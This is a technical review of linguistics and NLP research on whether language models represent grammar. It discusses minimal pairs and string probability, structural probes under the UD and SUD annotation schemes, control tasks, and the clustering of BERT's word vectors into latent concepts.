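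Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Tiredness or a long sentence can cause an error in performance without any gap in competence. Hu and Levy suggest a parallel for models, in which the probabilities a model assigns to sentences would be its competence and its answers to questions would be its performance.

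Critics don't accept this parallel between people and models. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) argues that people can recover from a shallow first reading by thinking again, and that models' systematic errors have no such straightforward explanation. The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it. But Hu and Levy point out that a model may correct an error when it gets examples or writes out its reasoning before answering, which is at least similar to a person thinking again.

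Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring side factors that can make a competent model fail. Unfamiliarity with the word "grammatical" would be such a factor. Hu's group observes that a model that had never encountered the word could have the same knowledge of structure and still be unable to answer.

Dentella and colleagues worry that this defence makes the claim of competence impossible to refute, because people can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models. But models also fail some tests based on probabilities, which don't require them to answer questions. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM, for example, scored 50% on agreement across an object relative clause. Such tests can refute a claim about a model's grammar, provided that probability is a reasonable measure of grammar.

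### How a message and an error combine

Whether it is a reasonable measure depends on how a sentence's message and its grammar combine, which Hu and colleagues work out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* The probability of a sentence adds up all the ways it could have arisen, with or without an error:

$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here s is the sentence and m is a message. The variable g is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error.

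To simplify, Hu and colleagues then assume that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence. For this to hold, they count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability ε that is about the same for every message. An error usually produces a sentence close to the intended one. If a speaker could make K different errors at each step, any particular single error has a probability of about ε/K.

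A grammatical sentence then owes nearly all its probability to its own message, because the chance that it arose as a slip from some other message is small:

$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m)$$

Now take s′, a version of the same sentence with one error. If no other message is close enough to produce it by a single slip, its probability is that of the message times that of the error:

$$\log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

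(The full derivation lets other messages contribute but assumes that their share is roughly constant.) Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

This is the argument for minimal pairs. If two sentences share a message, the difference between their log probabilities depends only on the error.

The next table uses invented numbers. Suppose that speakers make an error in one of every 100 sentences, and that each time they are equally likely to make any of ten different errors. A particular error then has a probability of one in 1,000.

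| Sentence | Probability of the message | Probability of the error | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | 1 in a million | – | 1 in a million |
| The dog bark. | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| The ocelot yodels. | 1 in 10 billion | – | 1 in 10 billion |
| The ocelot yodel. | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

In each pair, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times more probable. But "The dog bark" is ten times more probable than "The ocelot yodels", because people talk about barking dogs far more often. Any probability cut-off low enough to accept "The ocelot yodels" would also accept the ungrammatical "The dog bark".

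*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a longer, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. GPT-2 gave one 146 trillion times the probability of the other. The paper reports the rusty-key sentence as the more probable, but it probably has the two reversed, since the example is meant to show that a sentence with a common error can be more probable than a grammatical one with an unusual message.

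The theory also identifies bad pairs. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" isn't. But the second is probably a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", and both of those messages are more common than one about someone named Cordelia. A model could therefore give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability and still have learned how "herself" works.

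### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs from existing English and Chinese datasets. They used two models per language, a version of GPT-2 and a larger Llama 3 model. They measured how closely the two sentences in a pair matched in meaning by using another model to turn each sentence into a vector, then calculating the distance between the vectors.

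One prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message, and that the correlation should weaken as their meanings differ more. The results mostly fit this prediction. The correlation was strong in both languages and generally fell as the difference in meaning grew.

But this is weak support, because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities under almost any model, including one that only counts short sequences. The vectors are also inconclusive, since sentences with different words tend to have different vectors. A stricter test would vary the meaning while keeping the amount of shared wording fixed.

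The theory also predicts that the probability gap within a pair will match the gap in people's ratings. Those ratings depend on how sensible a sentence's message is and how serious its errors are. The sentences in a matched pair have nearly the same message, so its effect cancels out here too. The researchers tested this on 1,883 English pairs from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, using ratings people had given to each sentence on its own. They dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, such as an English pair made up of a sentence about apples falling a short fall and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

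The gaps correlated in both languages. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs with more distant meanings, as the theory predicts, but Chinese showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in distance or that the model producing the vectors was worse. With only 213 pairs, chance is another possibility.

The last prediction is that probability should do poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they aren't paired, as it did in the pooled English datasets. This result isn't evidence that a model lacks grammar, or that it has it, since a model with no grasp of grammar would also produce it.

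These results bear on the LI-Adger collection, where models trailed people by more than they did on BLiMP. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues took the larger gap as a more accurate picture of the models. Hu and colleagues reply that the pairs were not tightly matched, so the models may have lost points because the sentences differed in meaning. If so, LI-Adger's variety, though attractive, makes a low score hard to interpret.

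### Cold laptops

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a grammatical error lowers probability in a way that other oddities don't. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", changed the ending of each in four ways, and measured how much the surprisal rose in eight models, from Pythia-1b to versions of Qwen and OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

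| Kind of change | New ending | Rise in surprisal compared with "water cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Less common wording | cold beer | Smaller in all eight models |
| Ungrammatical order | water cold | – |
| Strange but possible | cold tears | No significant difference in seven, larger in one |
| Nonsensical | cold laptops | Larger in all eight |

Leivada and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer ungrammaticality from surprisal. They compare doing so to diagnosing trauma with a questionnaire on life satisfaction. If a researcher knows that exactly one of two people has the condition, the less satisfied person probably has it, but a low score from a stranger could have many causes.

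The conclusion is right, and the theory predicts the result. "Cold laptops" expresses a much less likely message than "cold water", so its probability should be much lower even though it is grammatical. Only "water cold" keeps the message of "cold water".

The analogy does identify a problem that remains even when both sentences have the same meaning. If every bad sentence in a test contains a grammatical error, any drop in probability will look like sensitivity to grammar. But "water cold" is also a rarer sequence than "cold water", so a model that only counted word pairs would get this pair right. A matched pair rules out meaning as the explanation, but ruling out the familiarity of the word sequence requires further controls, such as a comparison with an n-gram model.

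### Judgments without a pair or a question

Two studies from 2026 train probes on a model's internal vectors instead of using prompts or sentence probabilities. Wang and colleagues damaged each of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions, using the vector at the end of the sentence, and then applied it to ordinary grammar tests that were not in its training data.

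The probe separated good from bad unpaired English sentences better than probability did. Although it was trained only on English, it also worked in other languages. With the model Gemma-2-9B, a random good Swedish sentence outscored a random bad one 83% of the time using the probe, compared with 66% using probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability did better than the probe in all four models tested.

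The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible events from implausible ones, and a measure of grammar should ideally ignore that difference. Its scores also correlated only modestly with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, with datasets that include the sentences from the 2023 dispute. They subtracted the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones, and the probe classified new sentences by their position along the resulting direction. They report a clear separation between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences across a wide range of models. Probes trained on one phenomenon often worked on others, which would be surprising if the models represented each kind of error in an unrelated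 way.

These results weaken the objection that models can distinguish good sentences from bad ones only when researchers supply a pair, since the models also contain this information for single sentences. But the probes learned the boundary between good and bad from labelled examples, and neither experiment shows that a model uses that boundary when it writes or answers a question.

### Nested clauses and a few examples

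A separate dispute, over clauses inside clauses, depended on what the participants received before the test. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of a verb. One long item is "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man" and the outer verb "are" with "keys". The short version leaves out "near the cabinet".

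On the short sentences, the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With the three extra words, every model chose "hold" over the correct "holds" more often than not for one arrangement of nouns, in which the first and third were plural and the second singular, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". All the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it was further from its subject, so distance alone can't explain the failure.

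People did better than chance on such sentences in an earlier experiment, although they too found the inner verb harder than the outer one. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in processing nested structure. The comparison was loose because the earlier experiment was in Italian and the new one in English.

Andrew Lampinen challenged the comparison for another reason in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024). The human participants had received training before the test, while the models had been given no examples. When Lampinen put a few example sentences in the prompt, large models no longer did worse than people on the long nested cases. The examples could have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing an ability they already had. But the training could have done the same for people, so it is unfair to compare trained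 people with models given no examples.

Equal conditions can also mean making the task harder for people. In a 2025 replication, Goldberg and colleagues restricted rereading on a language task where people had outscored models. People became less accurate, and the gap closed. Leivada and colleagues consider the restriction unfair to people because their memory of a sentence fades within moments, while a model keeps the whole prompt available.

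The fair test condition depends on the claim. To find out what people know about grammar, researchers should let them reread, because people can know the rules of a sentence and still forget how it began. The same reasoning supports giving a model enough examples to make the task clear. If the claim is about handling a sentence after hearing it once, memory is part of what the test should measure, and models' advantage in memory is a real difference between them and people.

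## Dependency probes under two annotation schemes

Researchers train a probe on labels that follow an annotation scheme, a set of rules based on a particular analysis of language. Many probes of sentence structure use Universal Dependencies (UD). In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested whether a rival scheme would give different results.

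### Two trees for one sentence

A dependency tree connects every word in a sentence, except the root, to one other word, called its head. In "the cat", the head of "the" is "cat". *Counting trees* (2025) describes Universal Dependencies (UD) as a universal set of categories and guidelines, meant to make annotators treat similar constructions alike in every language. Some minimal pairs take their sentences from UD treebanks.

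UD links content words, such as verbs and nouns, directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which Kim Gerdes and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives more prominence to function words such as auxiliaries and prepositions. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", both schemes treat "dog" as the subject and "cat" as the object, but they differ on the four words below. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root.

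| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (root) | 1 | 0 |
| chased | none (root) | has | 0 | 1 |
| from | room | chased | 2 | 2 |
| room | chased | from | 1 | 3 |

In UD, "chased" is the root and "room" depends on it directly, with "from" attached to "room" as a marker. In SUD, "has" is the root, and the path to "room" runs through "chased" and then "from". The SUD tree is also taller. The "the" before "room" is four links from the root, while no word in the UD tree is more than two links from its root.

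Some languages express the meaning of "has" or "from" with a word ending, or not at all. The schemes differ because UD is designed so that the link between "chased" and "room" can stay the same in those languages, while SUD is designed to highlight such differences between languages.

### The structural probe

The usual tool for finding dependency trees in a model comes from Hewitt and Manning's *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). They asked whether the distances between a model's word vectors match the distances between the words in a tree, measured by the number of links on the path between them.

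A model's vectors also hold much information that has nothing to do with syntax, so the raw distances between them are of little use. The probe therefore learns a linear map, a matrix B that stretches, rotates and flattens the space of vectors. Training adjusts B, but not the language model, to make this error as small as possible:

$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{n_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\,\right|$$

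Here s is a sentence in the treebank with n_s words, d_T is the tree distance between words w_i and w_j, and h_i and h_j are their vectors. The last term is the squared distance between the vectors after the map is applied.

The annotation scheme determines the tree distance d_T. Suppose the squared distance between "chased" and "room" after the map is 1.3. Their tree distance is 1 in UD and 2 in SUD, so the error is 0.3 under UD and 0.7 under SUD. Training will therefore move the two words closer together under UD and farther apart under SUD.

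Distances show which words are linked but not which one is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second map, under which the squared length of a word's vector matches its depth in the tree.

On English news text annotated with Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links from layer 7 of the smaller BERT model, ignoring their direction. Linking each word to its neighbour would get 48.9% right. The probe reached 59.8% when applied to an untrained network layer on top of ordinary word vectors, so it could not produce good trees from just any vectors.

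Hewitt and Manning suggest that measuring distance helps to avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about how to choose heads for prepositional phrases and auxiliaries. This is partly true. The link between "has" and "chased" is the same in UD and SUD if we ignore its direction. But the choice of head for "from the room" changes which word is linked directly to "chased", so the distances change.

### Building and scoring a tree

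Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two maps to produce a complete tree, in which every word except the root has a head. The word with the smallest predicted depth becomes the root, and every other word must have a head with a smaller predicted depth than its own. A standard algorithm finds the tree with the smallest total distance that meets these conditions.

Their score is the unlabelled attachment score, the share of words that receive the right head. If a probe trained on SUD attaches "from" to "cat", as though the cat were from the room, but gets the other eight of the example's nine words right, it scores 89%. An error in depth can also block a link that the distances support. If the probe places "from" deeper than "room", "from" can't be the head of "room", however close the two vectors are.

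### Results in 13 languages

Kulmizev and colleagues used treebanks in 13 languages, each in its original UD version and in a version converted to SUD. Because of the conversion, nobody had to annotate the sentences again. The models were a multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and ELMo, an older LSTM-based model with a separate version for each language. They trained probes on each layer separately and on a weighted average of all the layers.

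UD came out ahead on average in both models. In BERT, its advantage began at layer 3 and reached three points at layer 7. It was four points for the weighted average, which was statistically significant. In Italian and Japanese, the advantage in BERT's best layers was more than ten points. Basque leaned towards SUD, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish had no clear preference. (For Turkish, the paper also gives example scores of 52% for UD and 43% for SUD, which are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.)

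The treebanks ranged from 3,664 sentences in Turkish to 48,814 in Russian, so the researchers repeated the BERT experiment with every treebank cut to the Turkish size. The difference between the schemes hardly changed.

They also checked whether SUD trees are simply harder to learn, by training full parsers that could adjust BERT itself. The parsers found the right head for 89.9% of words under UD and 89.6% under SUD. When the type of each link also had to be correct, SUD was slightly ahead, at 86.8% against 86.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

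### Tree height

The best predictor of the UD advantage was how much taller a language's trees became in SUD, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 13 languages. The table shows the nine languages that Kulmizev and colleagues single out in their conclusion. Adpositions are prepositions, such as "from", and postpositions, which follow the noun.

| Language | Adpositions (%) | Average height in UD | Average height in SUD | Better fit |
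|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | UD |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | No clear preference |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | No clear preference |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | No clear preference |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

Languages with many adpositions tend to have much taller trees in SUD, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Chinese helps separate them because it has few adpositions but a large difference in height, and it clearly favours UD. The Korean treebank keeps many function words attached to content words, and this earlier decision leaves little difference between the two schemes.

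The errors also suggest that UD does not merely move the difficulty to other words. A SUD probe must attach "from" to either "chased" or "cat", while a UD probe only has to attach it to the nearby "room" but must then attach "room" to either "chased" or "cat". We would therefore expect the UD probe to do worse than the SUD probe on nouns, but it did not.

Kulmizev and colleagues take the parser results to rule out learnability as an explanation. That seems right for a parser that can reshape the model's vectors, but a structural probe can only use one linear map to fit all distances and another to fit all depths. Taller trees may be harder to fit this way, so the UD advantage could come from the probe's limits as well as from how the models represent sentences.

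### Why a better fit doesn't show use

Even if the probe were ideal, a four-point advantage would mean only that UD trees are somewhat easier to read from the vectors. The same vectors yield SUD trees with moderate accuracy, which is unsurprising because the SUD trees were derived from the UD trees and require mostly the same information. A model could encode which words belong together without encoding either scheme's choice of heads.

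A model may also not use the information in its vectors to predict words. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained three kinds of UD probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared each model's probing score on BLiMP's acceptable sentences with its accuracy on the BLiMP pairs. None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy.

For four difficult paradigms, two on agreement and two on question-like constructions, they checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. They expected the model to get the pair right when the probe found the link and wrong when it didn't. This held only 40% to 60% of the time, about what one might see if the probe's success and the model's were unrelated.

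A comparison of 32 models could easily miss a modest relationship, but the results on individual pairs are harder to dismiss. They mean that a good UD score is poor evidence about what a model will do with a sentence. They don't prove that models ignore syntactic structure, since a probe can miss a link that the model relies on. To show that a model uses a structure, researchers have to change the relevant part of its vectors and see whether its predictions change accordingly.

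### Three schemes for semantic roles

The scheme also has an effect beyond syntax. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "John bought a book", the PropBank scheme labels John "Arg0", a numbered role that it uses for many verbs. VerbNet labels him "Agent", one of about 30 roles with general definitions. FrameNet labels him "Buyer", a role specific to buying situations. Across the same English sentences, the data contained 5 distinct labels from PropBank, 23 from VerbNet and 189 from FrameNet.

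The probe predicted a role from two of multilingual BERT's vectors, one for the verb and one for the participant. For each of the two words, it also learned how much weight to give each of the model's layers. English accuracy was similar across the schemes, between 92% and 96%, but the layer weights differed.

For the participant, the probe drew mainly on the layers useful for dependency syntax, whatever the scheme. For the verb, it used those layers under English PropBank but lower layers, which identify individual words, under VerbNet and FrameNet. Ian Tenney and colleagues had earlier used PropBank and found that role information follows syntax in BERT's layers. They might have described the order differently if they had used FrameNet.

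Part of this difference follows from the labels. A probe needs to detect that the verb is about buying to predict "Buyer", whereas "Arg0" requires much less information about the verb. The weights therefore reflect both the information each set of labels requires and how BERT organises meaning.

Annotations made under the same scheme can also differ between languages. The probe's results for German verbs under PropBank were similar to those under VerbNet and FrameNet. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the origin of the German PropBank labels, which came from a corpus that annotators had first labelled with FrameNet. The numbered roles stayed consistent within each FrameNet situation. A researcher who compared English and German without knowing this could mistake a difference in annotation for a difference between the languages.

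### Control tasks

A probe might also learn the labels from its training examples instead of finding them in the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. Since these labels have no linguistic basis, the probe can only memorise them. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and they call the difference between the two scores selectivity.

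On ELMo, with 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real tags, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random ones right. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

For dependency trees, the random rule attaches each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The small network scored 92.3% on the real heads and 93.0% on the random ones.

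Accuracy on random labels may depend on the vectors as well as the probe's own ability. A probe can memorise random labels more easily when a vector clearly identifies its word, and Hewitt and Liang found that this varies between ELMo's layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on random labels is due solely to the probe, after its own method scored 74.48% on a control task.

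Control tasks can't show which annotation scheme to use, because they compare a scheme with random labels rather than with another scheme. Hewitt and Liang's rule for dependencies doesn't depend on the real heads, so with the same sentences and probe, the control score would be practically identical for UD and SUD. Subtracting it from both probe scores would leave the gap between them unchanged. Researchers can reduce their dependence on any one scheme by testing several, or by using probes that form their own categories.

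### Word distance and depth in larger models

Structural probes have similar weaknesses on models larger than BERT and ELMo. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested them on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They trained the probes on UD's English Web Treebank, which has 16,622 hand-annotated sentences. They also used a newer version of the structural probe, the polar probe, which predicts the direction and type of each link.

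The probes' accuracy fell when linked words were further apart in the sentence and when they were deeper in the tree. The predictability of the words had little effect. At a depth of ten, the probes were about as accurate as the models' raw vectors, with no learned map applied. Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than the raw vectors or a guess based on word distance.

The researchers also generated 80,000 sentences from templates to vary these features separately. Three words between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a single prepositional phrase came between them, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked the verb to "cat" instead of "mouse" or to both, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones.

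The probe made more of these errors when the two nouns had the same number, whereas in agreement tests, nouns of the opposite number mislead models. This is another sign that the probe's tree does not directly record how the model chooses its verb.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training data are between neighbouring words, which may bias the probe. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover, or fail to encode it fully. If the probe itself handles depth poorly, SUD will tend to score lower than UD because its trees are taller, by an average of 1.7 links in the 13-language study. The 2025 experiment used only UD, so it can't show how much of the earlier difference this limitation explains.

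UD can also hide distinctions that a model makes. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, applied UD-trained probes to 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared questions such as these:

| Question | Words compared | UD distance | Distance according to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him, eat | 1 | Baseline |
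| What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat | 1 | Longer |
| What did she think he ate? | he, ate | 1 | Shorter |

The pattern held in most layers of each of the 13 models. Chen and Chin explain it with phases, which are units of structure in Chomsky's more recent theory. They assume that words inside the same completed phase are more closely connected. They present this as one possible explanation, and they regard UD trees as a lower bound on the syntax that models encode.

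The UD distance is constant, so the probe has the same target in all three questions, but its errors can still differ. The extra "to" could explain the longer distance, since word distance strongly affects these probes. Word distance can't explain the shorter one, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat". But a subject next to a tensed verb is very common in ordinary text, so the probe may have learned that pattern better.

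To rule out such explanations, Chen and Chin replaced the model's vector for the main verb with one from another type of question, such as "think" for "expect", and left the words unchanged. They measured the effect on the distance between this pair of words and on the distance between "what" and the embedded subject. In 8 of the 13 models, both distances changed as phase theory predicts, for swaps in either direction. Those models seem to carry information about clause type forward from the main verb. UD's labels distinguish some types of clause, but a probe trained only on distances does not use them. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models use the information about clause type to predict words.

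## Finding a model's categories without supplying the labels

A supervised probe can detect only the categories in its labels, so it will miss any other way a model sorts words. Two groups of researchers therefore extracted categories from the vectors and then compared them with linguists' categories.

### A yes-or-no task with hidden classes

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) reduced the labels to yes or no in *Asking without Telling*. In one task, the probe classified phrases such as "Pierre Vinken" as either named entities or ordinary noun phrases. The labels did not distinguish people from dates or places.

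The method, latent subclass learning, makes the probe reach its decision through N hidden classes (32 in the experiments). The probe gives each class a score by multiplying the phrase's vector x by a row of learned weights, W_i, and then combines the scores:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sigma\left(\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{W_i x}\right)=\frac{\sum_i e^{W_i x}}{1+\sum_i e^{W_i x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose there are three classes and "Pierre Vinken" gets scores of 0, 3 and −1 (invented numbers). The exponentials are 1, 20.1 and 0.4, which add up to 21.5. Applying σ to the logarithm of this sum gives the probability of "yes", which is 21.5 / 22.5, or 96%. The second class contributes 94% of the sum, so the phrase is assigned to that class. The labels don't specify which class should make the sum high.

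The formula allows the probe to use only one class. Michael and colleagues added two penalties based on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The first penalty is large when the probabilities, averaged over many phrases, are concentrated in a few classes. The second is large when the probabilities for a single phrase are spread across many classes. The table shows the penalties' effect on named entities with the large BERT model.

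| Penalties | Effective number of classes | Classes the probe wavers between, per phrase | Agreement with existing labels (F1) | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| First only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Second only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

With only the first penalty, the probe spread nearly every phrase across all 32 classes, and with only the second, it put everything in one class. Using both produced distinct classes, with some loss of accuracy.

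The agreement score is B-cubed F1, which combines precision and recall after each is averaged over all items. Suppose a class contains eight people and two places, and the data contain 16 people in all. Each of the eight people in the class gets a precision of 0.8, because eight of the ten items in the class are people, and a recall of 0.5, because the class contains half of all the people.

Existing labels had some influence before this comparison. Michael and colleagues tried different penalty strengths on two tasks and used the ones that agreed best with the labels to set the strength for all the main experiments.

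### Personhood, dates and small numbers

The main experiments compared BERT with ELMo. A third set of vectors came from BERT's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence.

| Task | BERT input layer | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Dependencies | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

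For comparison, a probe trained on the full set of named-entity labels scored 0.87, and putting every entity in a single class scored 0.23. F1 is hard to interpret when the number of classes differs. The input layer scored highest on semantic roles, but with only about three broad classes, which raise recall. A second measure, which compares how often two labels share a class with how often they would by chance, showed almost no information about the roles in those vectors.

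Agreement on individual labels is more informative. ELMo's classes matched the label for people with an F1 of 0.81, against 0.48 for BERT, which tended to group people with countries and nationalities. BERT did better on dates, with an F1 of 0.70 against ELMo's 0.38. Neither model had a recognisable class for events, laws or languages. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have a weaker category for people because it splits rare names into pieces.

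Both models also divided numbers differently from the existing labels, which separate cardinals such as "three" from ordinals such as "third". The hidden classes grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart. A supervised probe would not have revealed this grouping, because it would have learned the labels' division.

For semantic roles, the probe used the equivalent of about 20 classes, while the PropBank labels amount to about nine. It split PropBank's "Arg0" and "Arg1" into smaller groups, which is plausible because FrameNet divides these roles too. But the first penalty favors using many classes. On a task about whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the probe used 14 to 16 classes with ELMo and BERT, even though the annotation has only one positive category. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find fine structure,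 but it could also be an effect of the penalty. The penalty doesn't fix the number, however, since the probe used fewer than four classes on a set of relations such as "founded by", with the equivalent of 25 labels.

### Clustering BERT's word vectors

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) object that even a yes-or-no task affects which categories appear, so they grouped BERT's vectors without any task.

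They took 250,000 sentences from 2018 news articles, about five million words, and ran them through the smaller BERT model to get a vector for each word occurrence. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. Clustering 200,000 vectors needs about 400 gigabytes of memory, so they dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with closed-class words such as "the" and "of". About 210,000 occurrences remained.

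The clustering starts with every occurrence in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. Under Ward's criterion, it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the spread within groups:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2$$

Here n is the number of vectors in a group and m is their average. Merging continues until 1,000 groups remain. Because merging combines smaller groups into larger ones, the result is also a hierarchy.

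Annotators were involved only after the groups had been formed. Three of them looked at 279 randomly chosen groups from BERT's final layer, with the sentences the words came from, and decided whether each group was meaningful and what to call it. They judged 243 groups (87.1%) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring groups made sense as one larger group. The reported agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61 on whether a group was meaningful and 0.64 on whether a pair made sense as one group. These figures measure each annotator's agreement with the final consolidated answer, which the annotators' own votes helped to decide, so agreement between annotators was probably lower.

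Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 groups with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a group's words belonged to the same category. A group can match more than one category.

| Kind of category | Matching groups out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Word categories from categorial grammar | 87 |
| Type of phrase | 63 |
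| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 |
| Psychological word lists | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

Matches with part of speech rose to 50% when the researchers merged the tags into nine broad ones. A classifier built on BERT supplied the tags for four of the ten kinds, including part of speech, so some of the agreement may come from similarities between two versions of BERT.

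Some of the unmatched groups combined existing categories, such as several verb forms or singular and plural nouns for food. Others, such as a group of compound words, made sense but had no existing label, and some made no sense to the annotators. Many groups were narrower than any standard category. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for money, though a part-of-speech tagger labels both as numbers. Another group put "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate the person's sex.

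The resulting dataset has 174 concept labels and 997,195 labelled words, but people named only the groups of words. A second classifier learned the groups from the annotated sample and assigned words from two million new sentences to them. Its precision on held-out data was 75%, so the researchers kept only assignments made with at least 97% confidence. Building the dataset took far less labour than annotating a million words by hand, and people made nearly all the linguistic judgments after the clustering.

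### Choices that remain

Both methods leave researchers with decisions that affect the categories, such as the choice of yes-or-no task. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, this choice changed which model's classes agreed better with Universal Dependencies. When the task was to predict whether one word depends on another, ELMo scored 0.29 and BERT-large 0.19. When the task ignored which of the two words was the head, BERT-large scored 0.23 and ELMo 0.21.

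Clustering without a task avoids this problem, but Michael and colleagues point out that the clusters tend to follow the largest differences in the vectors, such as word identity, which may have little to do with the grammar being studied.

Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. After two standard methods gave unreliable results, Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 to avoid both very large groups and groups of fewer than five different words. With 100 groups, the percentages and the sums of money might have stayed in the same group.

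The distance measure is also a choice. Ward's method uses squared distance, so a few dimensions with large values can dominate. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compared only the signs of the numbers in each vector and ignored their size. Grouping words this way in four newer models, they found between 37,327 and 682,323 "concepts" per model and layer. Counts this different from 1,000 must depend partly on the method.

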